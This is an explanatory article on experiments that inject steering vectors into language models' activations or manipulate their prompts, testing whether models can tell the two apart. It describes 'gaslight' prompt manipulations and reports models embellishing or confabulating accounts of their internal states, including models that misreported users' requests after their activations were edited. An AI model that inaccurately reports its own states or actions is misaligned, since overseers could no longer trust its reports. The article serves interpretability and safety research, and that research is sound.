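# Can language models tell a prompt manipulation from a change to their internal activations?

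## What is the difference between steering a model through its prompt and steering it through its activations?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes a passage, computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. People who want a model to talk about a subject, such as sushi, usually ask for it in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Researchers with access to the model's inner workings can get the same result by leaving the prompt as it is and changing the numbers the model computes while it reads.

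Some models, when asked whether anyone has interfered with their activations, answer yes more often when someone has, and they occasionally name the right subject. They may be monitoring their own internal states, or they may register something odd and describe it in the words the question supplied. To decide between these explanations, we need to know roughly what happens inside a model when it reads a prompt and exactly what researchers do when they interfere.

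### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from the ones it receives. GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). A token's list at a given layer is called its activation, or hidden state. The list may have a few hundred numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

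Each layer reads the list it receives, computes a result and adds that result to the list. After three layers, a token's activation is its starting list plus the outputs of layers 1, 2 and 3. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever enters it stays there for later layers to read, unless one of them removes it.

Components called attention heads read from the stream of one token and write to the stream of a later one, so a word at the top of a prompt can affect an answer a page further down. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

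### Making a steering vector

An activation with 5,000 entries is a point in a space of 5,000 dimensions, and many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in that space. A steering vector is one such direction, which a researcher can add to the residual stream. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at the same layer, and subtracted one from the other.

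Most later work averages over many prompts, a method known as difference in means. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, used a variant of it. They gave the model the request "tell me something about sushi" and recorded the activation at the word "sushi". They did the same for each of 32 nouns, from "apple" and "football" to "vagueness" and "patience", and took the average, μ. The steering vector for a noun n is the activation for that noun minus the average, scaled to a length of one:

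v = (hₙ − μ) / ‖hₙ − μ‖

All 32 activations come from the same request, so subtracting the average removes what they have in common, such as being a noun and standing in a question. The resulting vector captures what sets sushi apart from the other nouns on the list.

To inject the concept, the researcher adds the vector, multiplied by a strength α, to an activation h while the model is reading some other text:

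h ← h + αv

In terms of the running sum, an injection is one more term, and one that no layer produced.

Suppose that activations had only two entries and the list only three nouns. Let the activation be (5, 6) for "sushi", (0, 1) for "democracy" and (1, −1) for "rivers". The average is (2, 2). Subtracting it from the activation for "sushi" leaves (3, 4), and dividing that by its length, 5, gives the steering vector (0.6, 0.8). Now suppose a token in an unrelated sentence has the activation (1, 3). Injecting the steering vector with a strength of 2 adds (1.2, 1.6), which changes the activation to (2.2, 4.6). Its component along the sushi direction rises from 3 to 5, while its component at right angles to that direction stays the same.

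### Where to inject, and how hard

To use the formula, a researcher must choose the layer, the strength and the tokens that receive the vector. Published experiments differ on all three. Singh and colleagues injected at every token of the last line of their prompt, "Trial 1: What do you detect?", and searched for the layer and strength at which each model was most accurate. For Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, the best layer was layer 2. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, whose experiments began this line of work, found in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that injection worked best about two thirds of the way through the layers of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Lindsey also kept injecting while the model wrote its answer. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues changed only one of ten candidate tokens. *From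 Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which studies steering but not detection, adds the vector at every token and uses a run with α set to 0 as the control.

A steering strength α that is too small has no visible effect, and one that is too large stops the model from answering the question. For example, when Lindsey injected "vegetables" at high strength, Opus 4.1 replied that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Values of α can't be compared directly across papers, because the papers scale their vectors differently. Singh and colleagues scaled their vectors to length one for most models but not for Google's Gemma 3, whose activations are very large. Zou and colleagues multiplied theirs by the size of the activation, so a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as the one already there. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, did no scaling.

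With suitable settings, steering a model through its activations can strongly affect the topic of its output. Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for a blank from those for the word "weddings" and added the resulting vector to the activations of GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model. At the best layer, more than 90% of the continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without the vector. The best-known demonstration is Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, which the company put online for 24 hours in 2024. Its researchers used a different method to find a pattern of activity that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge, then amplified it. When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

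### Doing the same with text

A prompt manipulation steers a model by changing the text it reads. Singh and colleagues started the user's message with a passage containing lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi", and did not edit the activations directly. They call these trials the gaslight condition.

Prompts and injections both change a model's activations. With a prompt, the model's own layers compute the change from the text, and attention heads carry it to later tokens, whereas an injection adds the change from outside the model's computation. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, write the effect of a steering prompt in the same form as an injection, as the difference between the activations with and without the extra text. Researchers have to measure whether the two methods also produce states that look different.

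Neither method is reliably stronger. Heyman and Vandeputte note that activation steering often does worse than prompting. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025), which compares the methods on writing summaries, reports that steering vectors give more control than prompts in small models and about the same in larger ones. This matters for any experiment that compares the two, because a difference in results could come from how strongly each method was applied rather than from the type of method.

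### What a reader of the text could find out

If a prompt contains a passage about being obsessed with sushi, someone who sees only the transcript can point to it and say that somebody is trying to push the model towards a topic. If a researcher injects the sushi vector instead, the prompt is identical to the one used on a trial with no injection, so the text holds no evidence either way. Zou and colleagues built their task around this point. A model that answers correctly must be drawing on something other than the words in front of it. Singh and colleagues call this privileged access, meaning that a report depends on internal states in a way that the input alone could not supply.

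An injected vector leaves no trace in the text until the model begins to write. The vector makes the model more likely to produce the word for the injected concept, which the model can then read in its own output. When Lindsey injected the vector for "amphitheaters", Opus 4.1 first answered that it detected nothing, then wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence where it made no sense, and then changed its answer to yes. Lindsey therefore counted a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the concept. Zou and colleagues are stricter and score only the first token of the answer.

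### Detection, identification and false alarms

An experiment of this type has many trials, and on each one the researcher tells the model that someone may have injected a "thought" and asks whether it notices one. Besides injection trials, there are control trials, which have neither an injection nor a prompt manipulation. Detection means reporting that an injection took place, and identification means naming the concept.

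A model can detect an injected concept without identifying it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) sort "yes" answers by whether they name the right concept, a wrong one or none, and count all three as detection. Identification can also happen without detection. To measure this, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, write the start of the model's answer, including the "yes", and leave the model to name the concept. They regard detection as more interesting than identification. If a researcher adds a "bread" direction at a late layer, it is no surprise that the model says "bread", but the direction has no such obvious connection with the word "yes".

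The hit rate is the share of injection trials on which the model reports an injection. The false alarm rate is the share of control trials, which have no injection, on which it reports one. The hit rate is uninformative without the false alarm rate, since a model that always answers "yes" scores 100%. Macar and colleagues describe a version of Gemma 3 that had been through only the first stage of training, on raw text. It reported an injection on about 40% of injection trials, but also on 42.3% of control trials.

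Psychologists met this problem long ago in experiments where people say whether they saw a faint stimulus. They used signal detection theory to separate sensitivity (how well a person tells stimulus from no stimulus) from bias (how ready the person is to say yes). *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the standard measure of sensitivity as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Hits of 84% with false alarms of 16% give a d′ of about 2, while equal rates give 0 however high they are. The formula doesn't work when there are no false alarms, because z(0) is minus infinity. This happens often with language models, and Macar and colleagues subtract one rate from the other instead.

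Singh and colleagues built their experiment around whether a model that reports tampering with its thoughts is responding to the tampering or to anything unusual. Even a high hit rate with no false alarms can't settle this if every trial is either an injection trial or a control trial, because "someone changed my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are then true on exactly the same trials. A model that reacted to anything out of the ordinary would score the same as one that could recognise an injection. A prompt that insists on sushi can also put a model into an unusual state without anyone touching its activations, and a model that reports an injection there has raised a false alarm.

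## What did the first detection experiments, with two possible answers, show?

Lindsey first published his injected-thought experiment in 2025. The best Claude models reported an injected thought and then named the right concept on about one injection trial in five, and they never reported an injected thought on control trials. Ben Brubaker writes in Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) that this "looked a lot like introspection".

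### The prompt, the injection and the scoring

In the prompt, Lindsey introduces himself as a researcher with access to the model's internals. He explains that he has found patterns in its activity that correspond to concepts, and that he can inject these patterns, or "thoughts", into its mind. He says he will do this on half of the trials and use the other half as controls. After a reply he has written for the model ("Ok."), he asks "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought is about. The model answers in its own words, but this two-way format allows only two verdicts, injection or no injection.

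Lindsey took 50 random words, such as "dust" and "secrecy", and made a vector for each by subtracting the average activation for 100 other words from the activation for that word. He added the vector at a single layer, from the line break before "Trial 1" through the last token of the answer. The model therefore processed the explanation of the experiment before the vector was added.

Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spaced throughout each model, with 50 trials for every combination. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. A successful answer had to be coherent, report an injected thought and identify the concept, and it could not name the concept before reporting the thought. An answer that opened with the word "dust" failed. So did "Yes, I detect a dust", because it suggests that the model detected dust itself rather than a thought about dust.

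The success rate is stricter than a hit rate because a trial in which the model reports an injection but names the wrong concept counts as a hit but not as a success.

### How often it worked

Lindsey tested nine publicly released Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best, with a success rate of about 20% at the best layer and strength. None of the nine gave a false positive in 100 control trials.

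The samples are small. A rate of 20% in 50 trials is about ten successes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Lindsey also chose the best setting after trying many, which inflates the success rate a little. Even so, the difference between ten in 50 and none in 100 is too large to attribute to luck.

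The other public models succeeded less often, and among them the more capable ones weren't reliably better. Models that had been through only the first stage of training raised many false alarms, as the early version of Gemma 3 did, and none scored above zero once Lindsey subtracted false alarms from successes. He also tested unreleased versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests, and some of these raised many false alarms too. When the Opus 4 version reported a thought that nobody had injected, it most often named "apple" or "elephant".

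In Opus 4.1, the success rate peaked sharply at the layer two thirds of the way through the model. When Lindsey injected at later layers, the model sometimes brought up the concept without reporting an injection, or reported one too late, as with "amphitheaters". Injection strengths of 2 and 4 worked about equally well. With weaker injections, the model usually said it detected nothing, and with stronger ones, the concept tended to dominate the answer, as "vegetables" did. In one of the odder failures, with the "ocean" vector, Opus 4.1 denied detecting an injected thought and then added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

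Detection also depended on the concept. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but it had some success with famous people, countries, objects and verbs. Some concepts went unreported at strengths where others were reported.

Lindsey also injected vectors with no known meaning. A random vector had to be as long as a concept vector at strength 8 before Opus 4.1 reported anything, and it then did so on only 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors, made by flipping the sign of every entry, worked about as well as the originals at strength 4. The words the model offered for these vectors, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made them up, but notes that it may still have detected that something was there.

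### Why the order of the words matters

The method fails four times out of five. But in Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, a news report on the experiment, Lindsey says the interesting thing is that the ability "emerged without training". Nobody had shown these models an injection before or rewarded them for reporting one.

The timing of the reports was also surprising. The model's opening words on successful trials ("I notice what appears to be an injected thought") already differ from those on control trials ("I don't detect any injected thought"). At that point the model has not yet written anything about the concept that it could read back.

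Lindsey contrasts this with a case where a researcher asks a model what it is thinking about while steering it toward the word "love". The model can begin with "I am thinking about", and the steering can then produce the last word, so the model doesn't need to detect the steering beforehand. If the model's answer starts with "yes", some earlier step must have responded to the injection and turned that response into a judgment that an injection occurred.

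A model could also say "yes" without detecting the injection, and Lindsey tested two ways this could happen. One is that the vectors might push the model toward agreeing with any question. To test this, he injected them while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Opus 4.1 didn't say yes more often than usual. Small models can fail this check. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, injections raised the odds of "yes" on factual questions by almost exactly as much as on the question about injected thoughts.

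The second possibility is that the vector makes the model more likely to talk about bread, and saying yes is the easiest way to bring it up. Lindsey reworded the question so that a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept. Opus 4.1 still reported the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

### What the model may be making up

Opus 4.1 usually wrote much more than a "yes" and a word. When Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, it described the thought as overly intense and unnaturally prominent. It claimed to have emotional reactions when he injected vectors for "shutdown" and "appreciation". Lindsey can verify only the initial detection and the name of the concept. He warns that the rest may be embellishment, probably encouraged by the wording of the prompt.

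The doubtful details include the model's statements about where the thought came from. With "poetry", Opus 4.1 described something arriving from outside its usual process. With "secrecy", it was unsure whether the thought was an injection or its own reflection on the task. With "constellations", it wrote that the thought felt "artificially placed", explaining that nothing in the conversation had to do with stars. That is a good reason to call the thought out of place, but it isn't evidence that anyone edited an activation. The prompt had already suggested that explanation.

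### Two hypotheses, one set of trials

Every trial in Lindsey's experiment is either an injection trial or a control trial, so it has the problem that Singh and colleagues set out to fix. The two hypotheses about what a "yes" responds to line up like this:

| Trial | "My activations were changed" | "My state is unusual" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | True | True | Yes |
| Control | False | False | No |

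The two middle columns are identical, and no change of scoring can distinguish them, because every measure of detection in a two-way format depends only on the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F. With equal numbers of injection and control trials, for example, accuracy is (H + 1 − F) / 2. Suppose one model has a mechanism that responds only to edited activations, and another has a mechanism that responds to anything that doesn't fit the context. If each detects a fifth of the injections and gives no false alarms on control trials, both have H = 0.2, F = 0 and an accuracy of 60%. If both mechanisms improve until they detect every injection, still with no false alarms, both models score 100%.

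Running more trials would make the estimates of H and F more precise, but it wouldn't show which of the two models is correct, because every possible set of results has the same probability under both. Their predictions would differ only on a trial like the one with the sushi prompt, which Lindsey's experiment doesn't include.

Lindsey's controls targeted other explanations and don't rule this one out. Neither hypothesis predicts that an injection would make a model say that humans can breathe underwater, so asking about that doesn't distinguish them. The timing doesn't distinguish them either, because a model could detect that its state is odd before it writes anything.

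Opus 4.1 detected random vectors less easily than concept vectors of the same length. A model that responded to any large disturbance should have detected both equally easily, so this result counts against the simplest version of the anomaly account, in which "unusual" just means "strongly disturbed". The result is still consistent with a version in which the model responds to a meaningful concept that doesn't belong in the conversation.

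Another of Lindsey's variations shows that the wording of the question may affect the answers. He dropped the explanation about injected thoughts and asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual. It said yes on 20% of trials without an injection and on 42% with one, but only 2 of the 50 answers on injection trials gave any sign that it had recognised the concept. So injections can raise the rate of "yes" even when the question doesn't mention tampering. Lindsey ran further experiments, on injected words alongside written sentences and on answers he had written in the model's place, but in none of them did he ask the model which kind of interference had occurred.

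### How much of the result survives

Lindsey suggests anomaly detection as a possible mechanism. He notes that it would have to be fairly sophisticated, because what counts as a normal activation depends on the prompt. It might also cover only some directions in activation space, which would explain why the model misses some concepts. His definition of introspective awareness allows for this mechanism, since the model may internally recognize only that a thought was unusual given the context. Zou and colleagues likewise don't treat anomaly detection as an alternative to introspection, provided that the report depends on an internal change and isn't a direct translation of it into words.

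Much of the dispute is therefore about how strong a claim the experiment can support. The weaker claim is that Opus 4.1's answers depend on its activations in a way that the text can't explain. The confound doesn't affect this claim, because the prompt was the same on every trial, and Singh and colleagues grant that the design guarantees privileged access. The stronger claim, that the model can tell that someone has intervened on its activations, doesn't follow from the results.

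Researchers outside Anthropic can't inject vectors into Claude, so they can't add the missing kind of trial to Lindsey's own experiment. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) says more generally that only the leading companies can directly assess the most plausible candidates for introspection.

Several open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download and edit, show the same pattern. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues report moderate detection rates and no false alarms for Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B, and *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes the effect in a smaller Qwen model. Singh and colleagues found it in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, though Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. They remark that, if such scores measured introspection, Llama would be much better at it than Claude. The comparison is loose, since Lindsey's 20% counts only answers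 that also name the right concept. Still, Singh and colleagues had models that pass the two-way test and whose activations they could edit themselves.

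## How much does the failure on the three-way test prove?

Singh and colleagues added the kind of trial that Lindsey's experiment lacks, the gaslight trial, which has a prompt manipulation and no injection. They ran these trials in the two-way format and also in a three-way test, where a model can answer "injection", "prompt manipulation" or "neither". None of the models they tested could reliably tell injections from prompt manipulations. They take this as a sign that models succeed in the two-way test by detecting anomalies in general. The failure alone doesn't establish that explanation, because a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability in question.

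Two groups have replied in print. Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal anomaly as a form of introspection, so they reject the contrast between the two. *Latent Introspection* does not claim to have found self-monitoring in the strong sense, and leaves open whether the signal it measured could distinguish the two interventions. Neither group raised the objections about misreading the task, unequal strength and the choice of layer. Those objections follow from the design and the numbers that Singh and colleagues published.

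### Errors that reading could have prevented

In the three-way prompt, the researcher tells the model that they will inject a thought on a third of the trials, manipulate the prompt "to make you talk about a certain word" on another third, and do nothing on the rest. On a gaslight trial, the manipulation is visible in the prompt, in lines such as "Nothing matters except sushi". A model can classify such a trial correctly without access to its activations, so a wrong answer can't show that it lacks such access. The model may have taken the passage as an instruction to follow rather than text to classify. Or it may have understood "injecting a thought" loosely enough to include telling someone that they can't stop thinking about sushi.

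The anomaly account doesn't predict these errors on its own. A model that detects only that something is unusual could still check the prompt, answer "prompt manipulation" if it found a passage promoting sushi, and answer "injection" if it didn't. It would pass without tracking changes to its activations. A model that did track them could also fail because it misunderstood the options.

The injection trials are more informative, because their text is the same as on control trials and contains no passage to misread. When Singh and colleagues presented the task as a conversation, Llama-3.1-70B answered "injection" on 40.2% of injection trials and "prompt manipulation" on 37.6%, although nothing in the text supports the second answer. A model that detects something but can't classify it would produce a nearly even split like this. On gaslight trials, it answered "injection" 17.3% of the time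 and "prompt manipulation" 27.7%.

Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-72B provide less evidence that models confuse injections with prompt manipulations. Gemma leaned heavily towards "neither", and Qwen reported an intervention of either kind on a few percent of trials at most. A model that answers "neither" when there was an injection has missed it rather than misidentified it. The evidence of confusion therefore comes from models that often report injections, especially Llama-3.1-70B.

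### Unequal pushes

Singh and colleagues used the same 32 nouns for both interventions but didn't match them for strength. They tuned the injection to each model but used one fixed list of 18 insistent lines for the gaslight trials. The passage also stays in the prompt, where attention heads can attend to it at every layer while the model answers, whereas in most of the models the injection affected one line of text at one layer. Gemma was the exception, because injecting into the prompt alone didn't change its responses to neutral prompts, so the researchers kept injecting while it answered.

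If report rates reflect how strongly each manipulation affected a model, the results suggest that the gaslight passage had a stronger effect than the injection on Gemma and a weaker one on Llama. In the two-way format, Gemma reported an injection on 10.9% of injection trials and 48.5% of gaslight trials. In the three-way format, Llama reported some kind of intervention on 78% of injection trials and 45% of gaslight trials.

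A weak injection can explain why a model answers "neither", but not why Llama chose the wrong kind of intervention in 48% of the injection trials where it reported one. A difference in strength should also make the two kinds of trial easier to tell apart, since even a model that sensed only the strength of an intervention would respond to them differently.

Zou and colleagues used a text control that is too weak, whereas the gaslight passage may be too strong. Their models had to identify which of ten candidate words had received an injection. When the researchers wrote the concept's word in the candidate position and injected nothing, the models seldom picked that position. Writing "sushi" therefore doesn't have the same effect as injecting the concept. But one word in a list is hardly an anomaly, so the control doesn't show how these models would respond to a passage about being obsessed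 with sushi.

A fair comparison would use a passage and an injection that affect the output equally. For example, a researcher could adjust the injection's strength until the model mentioned sushi as often as it does with the passage, then run the three-way test at that strength.

### Injecting close to the input

The best settings in Singh and colleagues' search were all at layers 2 to 8. Other researchers, including Lindsey with Opus 4.1, had the most success much deeper in the network. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used layer 37 of 62 in Gemma 3 27B, a model Singh and colleagues also tested, and found that components at about 70% of the model's depth were necessary for detection.

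By layer 2 of Llama's 80 layers, the model has added very little to the token's starting list. Injecting a sushi vector there is a bit like replacing the word with a slightly different one, and the remaining 78 layers then process the result as they would any text. A model that calls this a prompt manipulation is wrong about what the researcher did but partly right about where the change entered. The same answer would be much harder to excuse for an injection two thirds of the way up, after most of the layers have run.

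Singh and colleagues can reply that they chose the settings most favourable to the model. They ran 500 trials for each combination of layer and strength, spread over all the nouns, and then repeated the best combinations with 250 trials per noun. If injections at a later layer were easier to detect, they should have found that layer in this search.

This is a good reply, but it has gaps. The search covered only some of the layers, and for Qwen-3-32B it stopped at layer 31 of 64. It also looked for the setting at which injections were easiest to detect, which may not be the one at which they are easiest to tell from a prompt manipulation. Macar and colleagues chose layer 37 because the model most often both reported the injection and named the concept there, and that criterion may favour later layers. Searching on detection alone can also mislead. According to *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025),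 strong injections at early layers can look like successful detection when they have only made "yes" more likely in general. Repeating the three-way test at two thirds of each model's depth would resolve most of these doubts without new methods.

### Wording and order

Results in this field change a lot with the wording of the question. Singh and colleagues wrote each prompt in two versions, a plain instruction and a conversation. With the plain instruction, Llama-3.1-70B favoured the answer "injection" regardless of the trial. Lindsey's two-way result replicated in Gemma only with the conversational version.

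In Zou and colleagues' task, changing only the answer labels had large effects. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" on 97% of control trials when the labels were letters in alphabetical order, and on 13% when they were digits in random order.

*Latent Introspection* has the widest comparison, with 24 prompts that combine four descriptions of the intervention with six choices of background text (five texts or none). Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of control trials answered correctly, so guessing scores 50%. With a true description of the intervention, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored between 42% and 70%, depending on the background text. It reached 84% with the best prompts, one of which asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and included meaningless filler text. Qwen2.5-72B, which almost never reported an injection in Singh and colleagues'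 tests, scored 55% without background text and between 79% and 94% with each of the five texts. For Llama-3.3-70B, a document explaining how a model could introspect lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. Because accuracy can vary this much with the prompt, a model's failure on two prompts is weak evidence about its abilities.

However, one comparison from the same experiment supports Singh and colleagues. Some prompts falsely told Qwen that the researchers had retrained its weights to favour a concept. With the introspection document, Qwen's accuracy was 84% under this false description and 70% under the true one. Qwen seems to detect that something has happened and to answer as though whatever explanation the question offers were correct.

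### Sensitivity and response bias

Some of the variation may come from response bias rather than sensitivity. Bias can look like ability even in the two-way format. Macar and colleagues removed a direction in Gemma's activation space associated with refusing requests. At the injection strength they used for this comparison, hits rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Hits minus false alarms rose from 11 points to 57, which looks like a large improvement.

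But a hit rate of 63.8% and a false alarm rate of 7.3% give a d′ of 1.8. Under the standard signal detection model, a Gemma with the same d′ and a hit rate of 10.8% would have a false alarm rate of about 0.1%, which is hard to distinguish from the 0% that the researchers observed. The unmodified model may have been just as sensitive, but with a higher threshold for saying yes.

A model can be biased in more ways when there are three answers. Singh and colleagues put the options in random order, because models are sensitive to the order. This keeps a bias toward the first option from favoring any one answer, but it also makes that bias look like an inability to tell the cases apart. Suppose a model picks the first option on 60% of trials and answers correctly on the rest. On injection trials it would answer "injection" 60% of the time and give each of the other answers 20% of the time, even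 though it could identify the right answer every time. Order effects can't by themselves produce Llama's nearly even split, but a preference for the words "prompt manipulation" could.

A score without this problem has to compare how the answers divide on different kinds of trial. Let I and P be the shares of "injection" and "prompt manipulation" answers, and define

S = ln(I / P) on injection trials − ln(I / P) on gaslight trials

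If a bias toward the word "injection" doubles the odds of that answer on every trial, both ratios double and S stays the same. S is 0 for a model that can't tell the two interventions apart. A model that named the right intervention in 84% of its reports on each kind of trial would score 3.3. Llama scores 0.07 − (−0.47) = 0.54. Its answers therefore depend on which intervention took place, but only weakly, and even this result may be uncertain because detection varied widely from noun to noun.

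S still doesn't show where the sensitivity comes from, since all of it could come from Llama reading the gaslight passage. Replacing the gaslight trials in the formula with control trials would fix this, because the injection and control trials use identical text. The score would then measure whether an injection makes "injection" reports more likely relative to the other kind, or makes both more likely in equal proportion. An equal proportional increase would be much better evidence for the anomaly account than overall accuracy is.

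Counting answers is also a crude way to measure such shifts. *Introspection or entropy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses logits, the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. It compares how much an injection changes the score for "YES" with the change on unrelated factual questions. In the three-way test, the model must begin its answer with 1, 2 or 3, so a researcher could read the scores for those digits directly and average them over the six possible orders of the options. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* instead replaces the yes-or-no question with formats in which a general push towards "yes" can't help. This removes one bias, but Zou and colleagues' labels show that others remain.

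### Models from 2024 and 2025

The failure on the three-way test doesn't directly show anything about the frontier models of 2026. The test used Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which came out in 2024, and Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, which came out in 2025. The groups that replied to Singh and colleagues also used open-weight models from these years, and the largest model Zou and colleagues used has 12 billion parameters.

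*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (November 2026) has the same limit because it tested only models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When their internal states were edited, the models didn't notice and confidently misreported what the user had asked for. The paper calls it an open question whether closed frontier models would fail in the same way.

Existing results show no simple trend that predicts whether a newer model would do better. With the introspection document, Qwen2.5-72B did better than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but Llama-3.3-70B did worse. Among the Claude models Lindsey tested, the more capable ones weren't reliably better, apart from the top two. A newer model would probably do better on the gaslight trials just because it reads and follows instructions better. That would raise its overall accuracy even if its access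 to its own activations hadn't changed, so any change in that access would again have to be judged from the injection and control trials.

### What the result does establish

These objections weaken the case that models detect only anomalies. But Gemma's results are still a counterexample to the inference that Singh and colleagues set out to challenge, that a model tracks changes to its activations if it reports injections and gives no false alarms on control trials. In the two-way format, Gemma never reported an injection on a control trial, but it reported one on almost half of the gaslight trials, when nobody had edited its activations.

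The counterexample doesn't depend on equal strength or on the choice of layer, and Gemma had no third option to misunderstand. If Gemma took "injected thought" to include being told to obsess about sushi, as a defender could argue, then its "yes" on injection trials may have that broader meaning too. Success in the two-way format is not by itself evidence that a model tracks changes to its activations.

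## What are models responding to when they report an injected thought?

Gemma's false alarms on gaslight trials show that its reports depend on something broader than an edited activation. An injection may simply make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. It may trigger an internal signal that something is odd, without identifying what. Or the model may have quite specific information about the injection but fail to report it. Two groups have also looked for the parts of the network that produce the reports. Most of this work compares injection trials only with control trials, so we often have to infer what it implies for prompt manipulations.

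### A general push toward "yes"

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B a neutral sentence, such as "The door opens slowly", and told it that they might inject a thought there. They added the vector only at that sentence's tokens, then subtracted the model's logit for "NO" from its logit for "YES". Without an injection, the difference was −3.96, a clear preference for "NO". They counted any increase in this difference (a positive shift) as a detection. By that measure, accuracy was 97.3% for the strongest injections at the first layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

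They then injected the same vectors, at the same layers and strengths, while asking factual questions whose answer is no, such as whether the Earth is flat. This gives a corrected score:

corrected score = shift on the detection question − shift on the factual questions

Llama-3.1-8B's answers shifted toward saying that it had detected a thought, and they shifted about as much toward saying that the Earth is flat. At the setting with 97.3% accuracy, the two shifts were 3.19 and 3.22. Over all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, and the corrected score averaged −0.01.

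The comparison uses logits because counting answers can miss a shift of this size. A shift of 3.2 multiplies the odds of "YES" by about 24. Starting from −3.96, that raises the probability of "YES" from 2% to roughly 32%, if we ignore all other answers. Starting from −10, it raises the probability from 0.005% to 0.1%, so the model still answers no. Lindsey's control with unrelated questions counted answers, so it could have missed a similar shift in Opus 4.1.

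The correction also has a weakness, because it assumes that an injection with no special connection to the detection question would shift every question equally. A later self-published replication on 14 open-weight models found otherwise. The corrected score was again about zero on average, but it ranged from +4.14 in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.83 in one with 32 billion. The size of a shift depended largely on the model's initial preference. The more firmly a model favoured "no", the further an injection moved it toward "yes", and firm preferences for "yes" shrank as well. Injections may therefore make models less certain rather than more inclined to say "yes". If so, a fair control needs factual questions on which the model is initially about as confident as on the detection question.

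Hahami and colleagues also gave Llama-3.1-8B two tasks in which a push toward "yes" doesn't help. In one, they injected a vector into one of ten sentences and had the model complete a statement giving the sentence's number. The model answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In the other, they made injections of different strengths into two sentences, and the model picked the stronger one up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both results came from injections in the first few layers, and accuracy fell to chance for injections in much later layers. So even this small model has usable information about the injection, although its yes-or-no answers don't reflect it.

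Hahami and colleagues traced that information through the network. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in layer 3 increased their attention most at the injected sentence. The model needed roughly another 15 layers to turn the information into an answer, while the disturbance faded. They conclude that the model uses the same general machinery for this as for ordinary content, rather than a dedicated circuit for introspection.

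If they are right, text should be able to trigger the same process. Heads that attend to whatever stands out would presumably attend to one sentence about being obsessed with sushi among nine neutral ones. An insistent passage could also make a model less certain of its answers in general. Neither study tested this. Hahami and colleagues used only neutral sentences, and nobody in either study gave a model a manipulative prompt and then asked it whether the Earth is flat.

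### Questions about hands and cows

A general push toward "yes" doesn't explain the reports of much larger models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection on 4% to 54% of its coherent trials and Llama on 4% to 32%. Neither model gave a false alarm, though the researchers ran only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

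Each model then answered 20 factual questions, with 750 injection trials per question. Among the questions that Qwen normally answered "no", only one got a "yes" on more than 3% of injection trials: "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", at 22.7%. For Llama, the only such question was whether snakes have eyelids, at 11.2%. The internal scores were consistent with these answers. At most layers, injections left the odds of "yes" on these questions unchanged or lowered them. Hahami and colleagues found the opposite at early layers in the 8-billion-parameter model.

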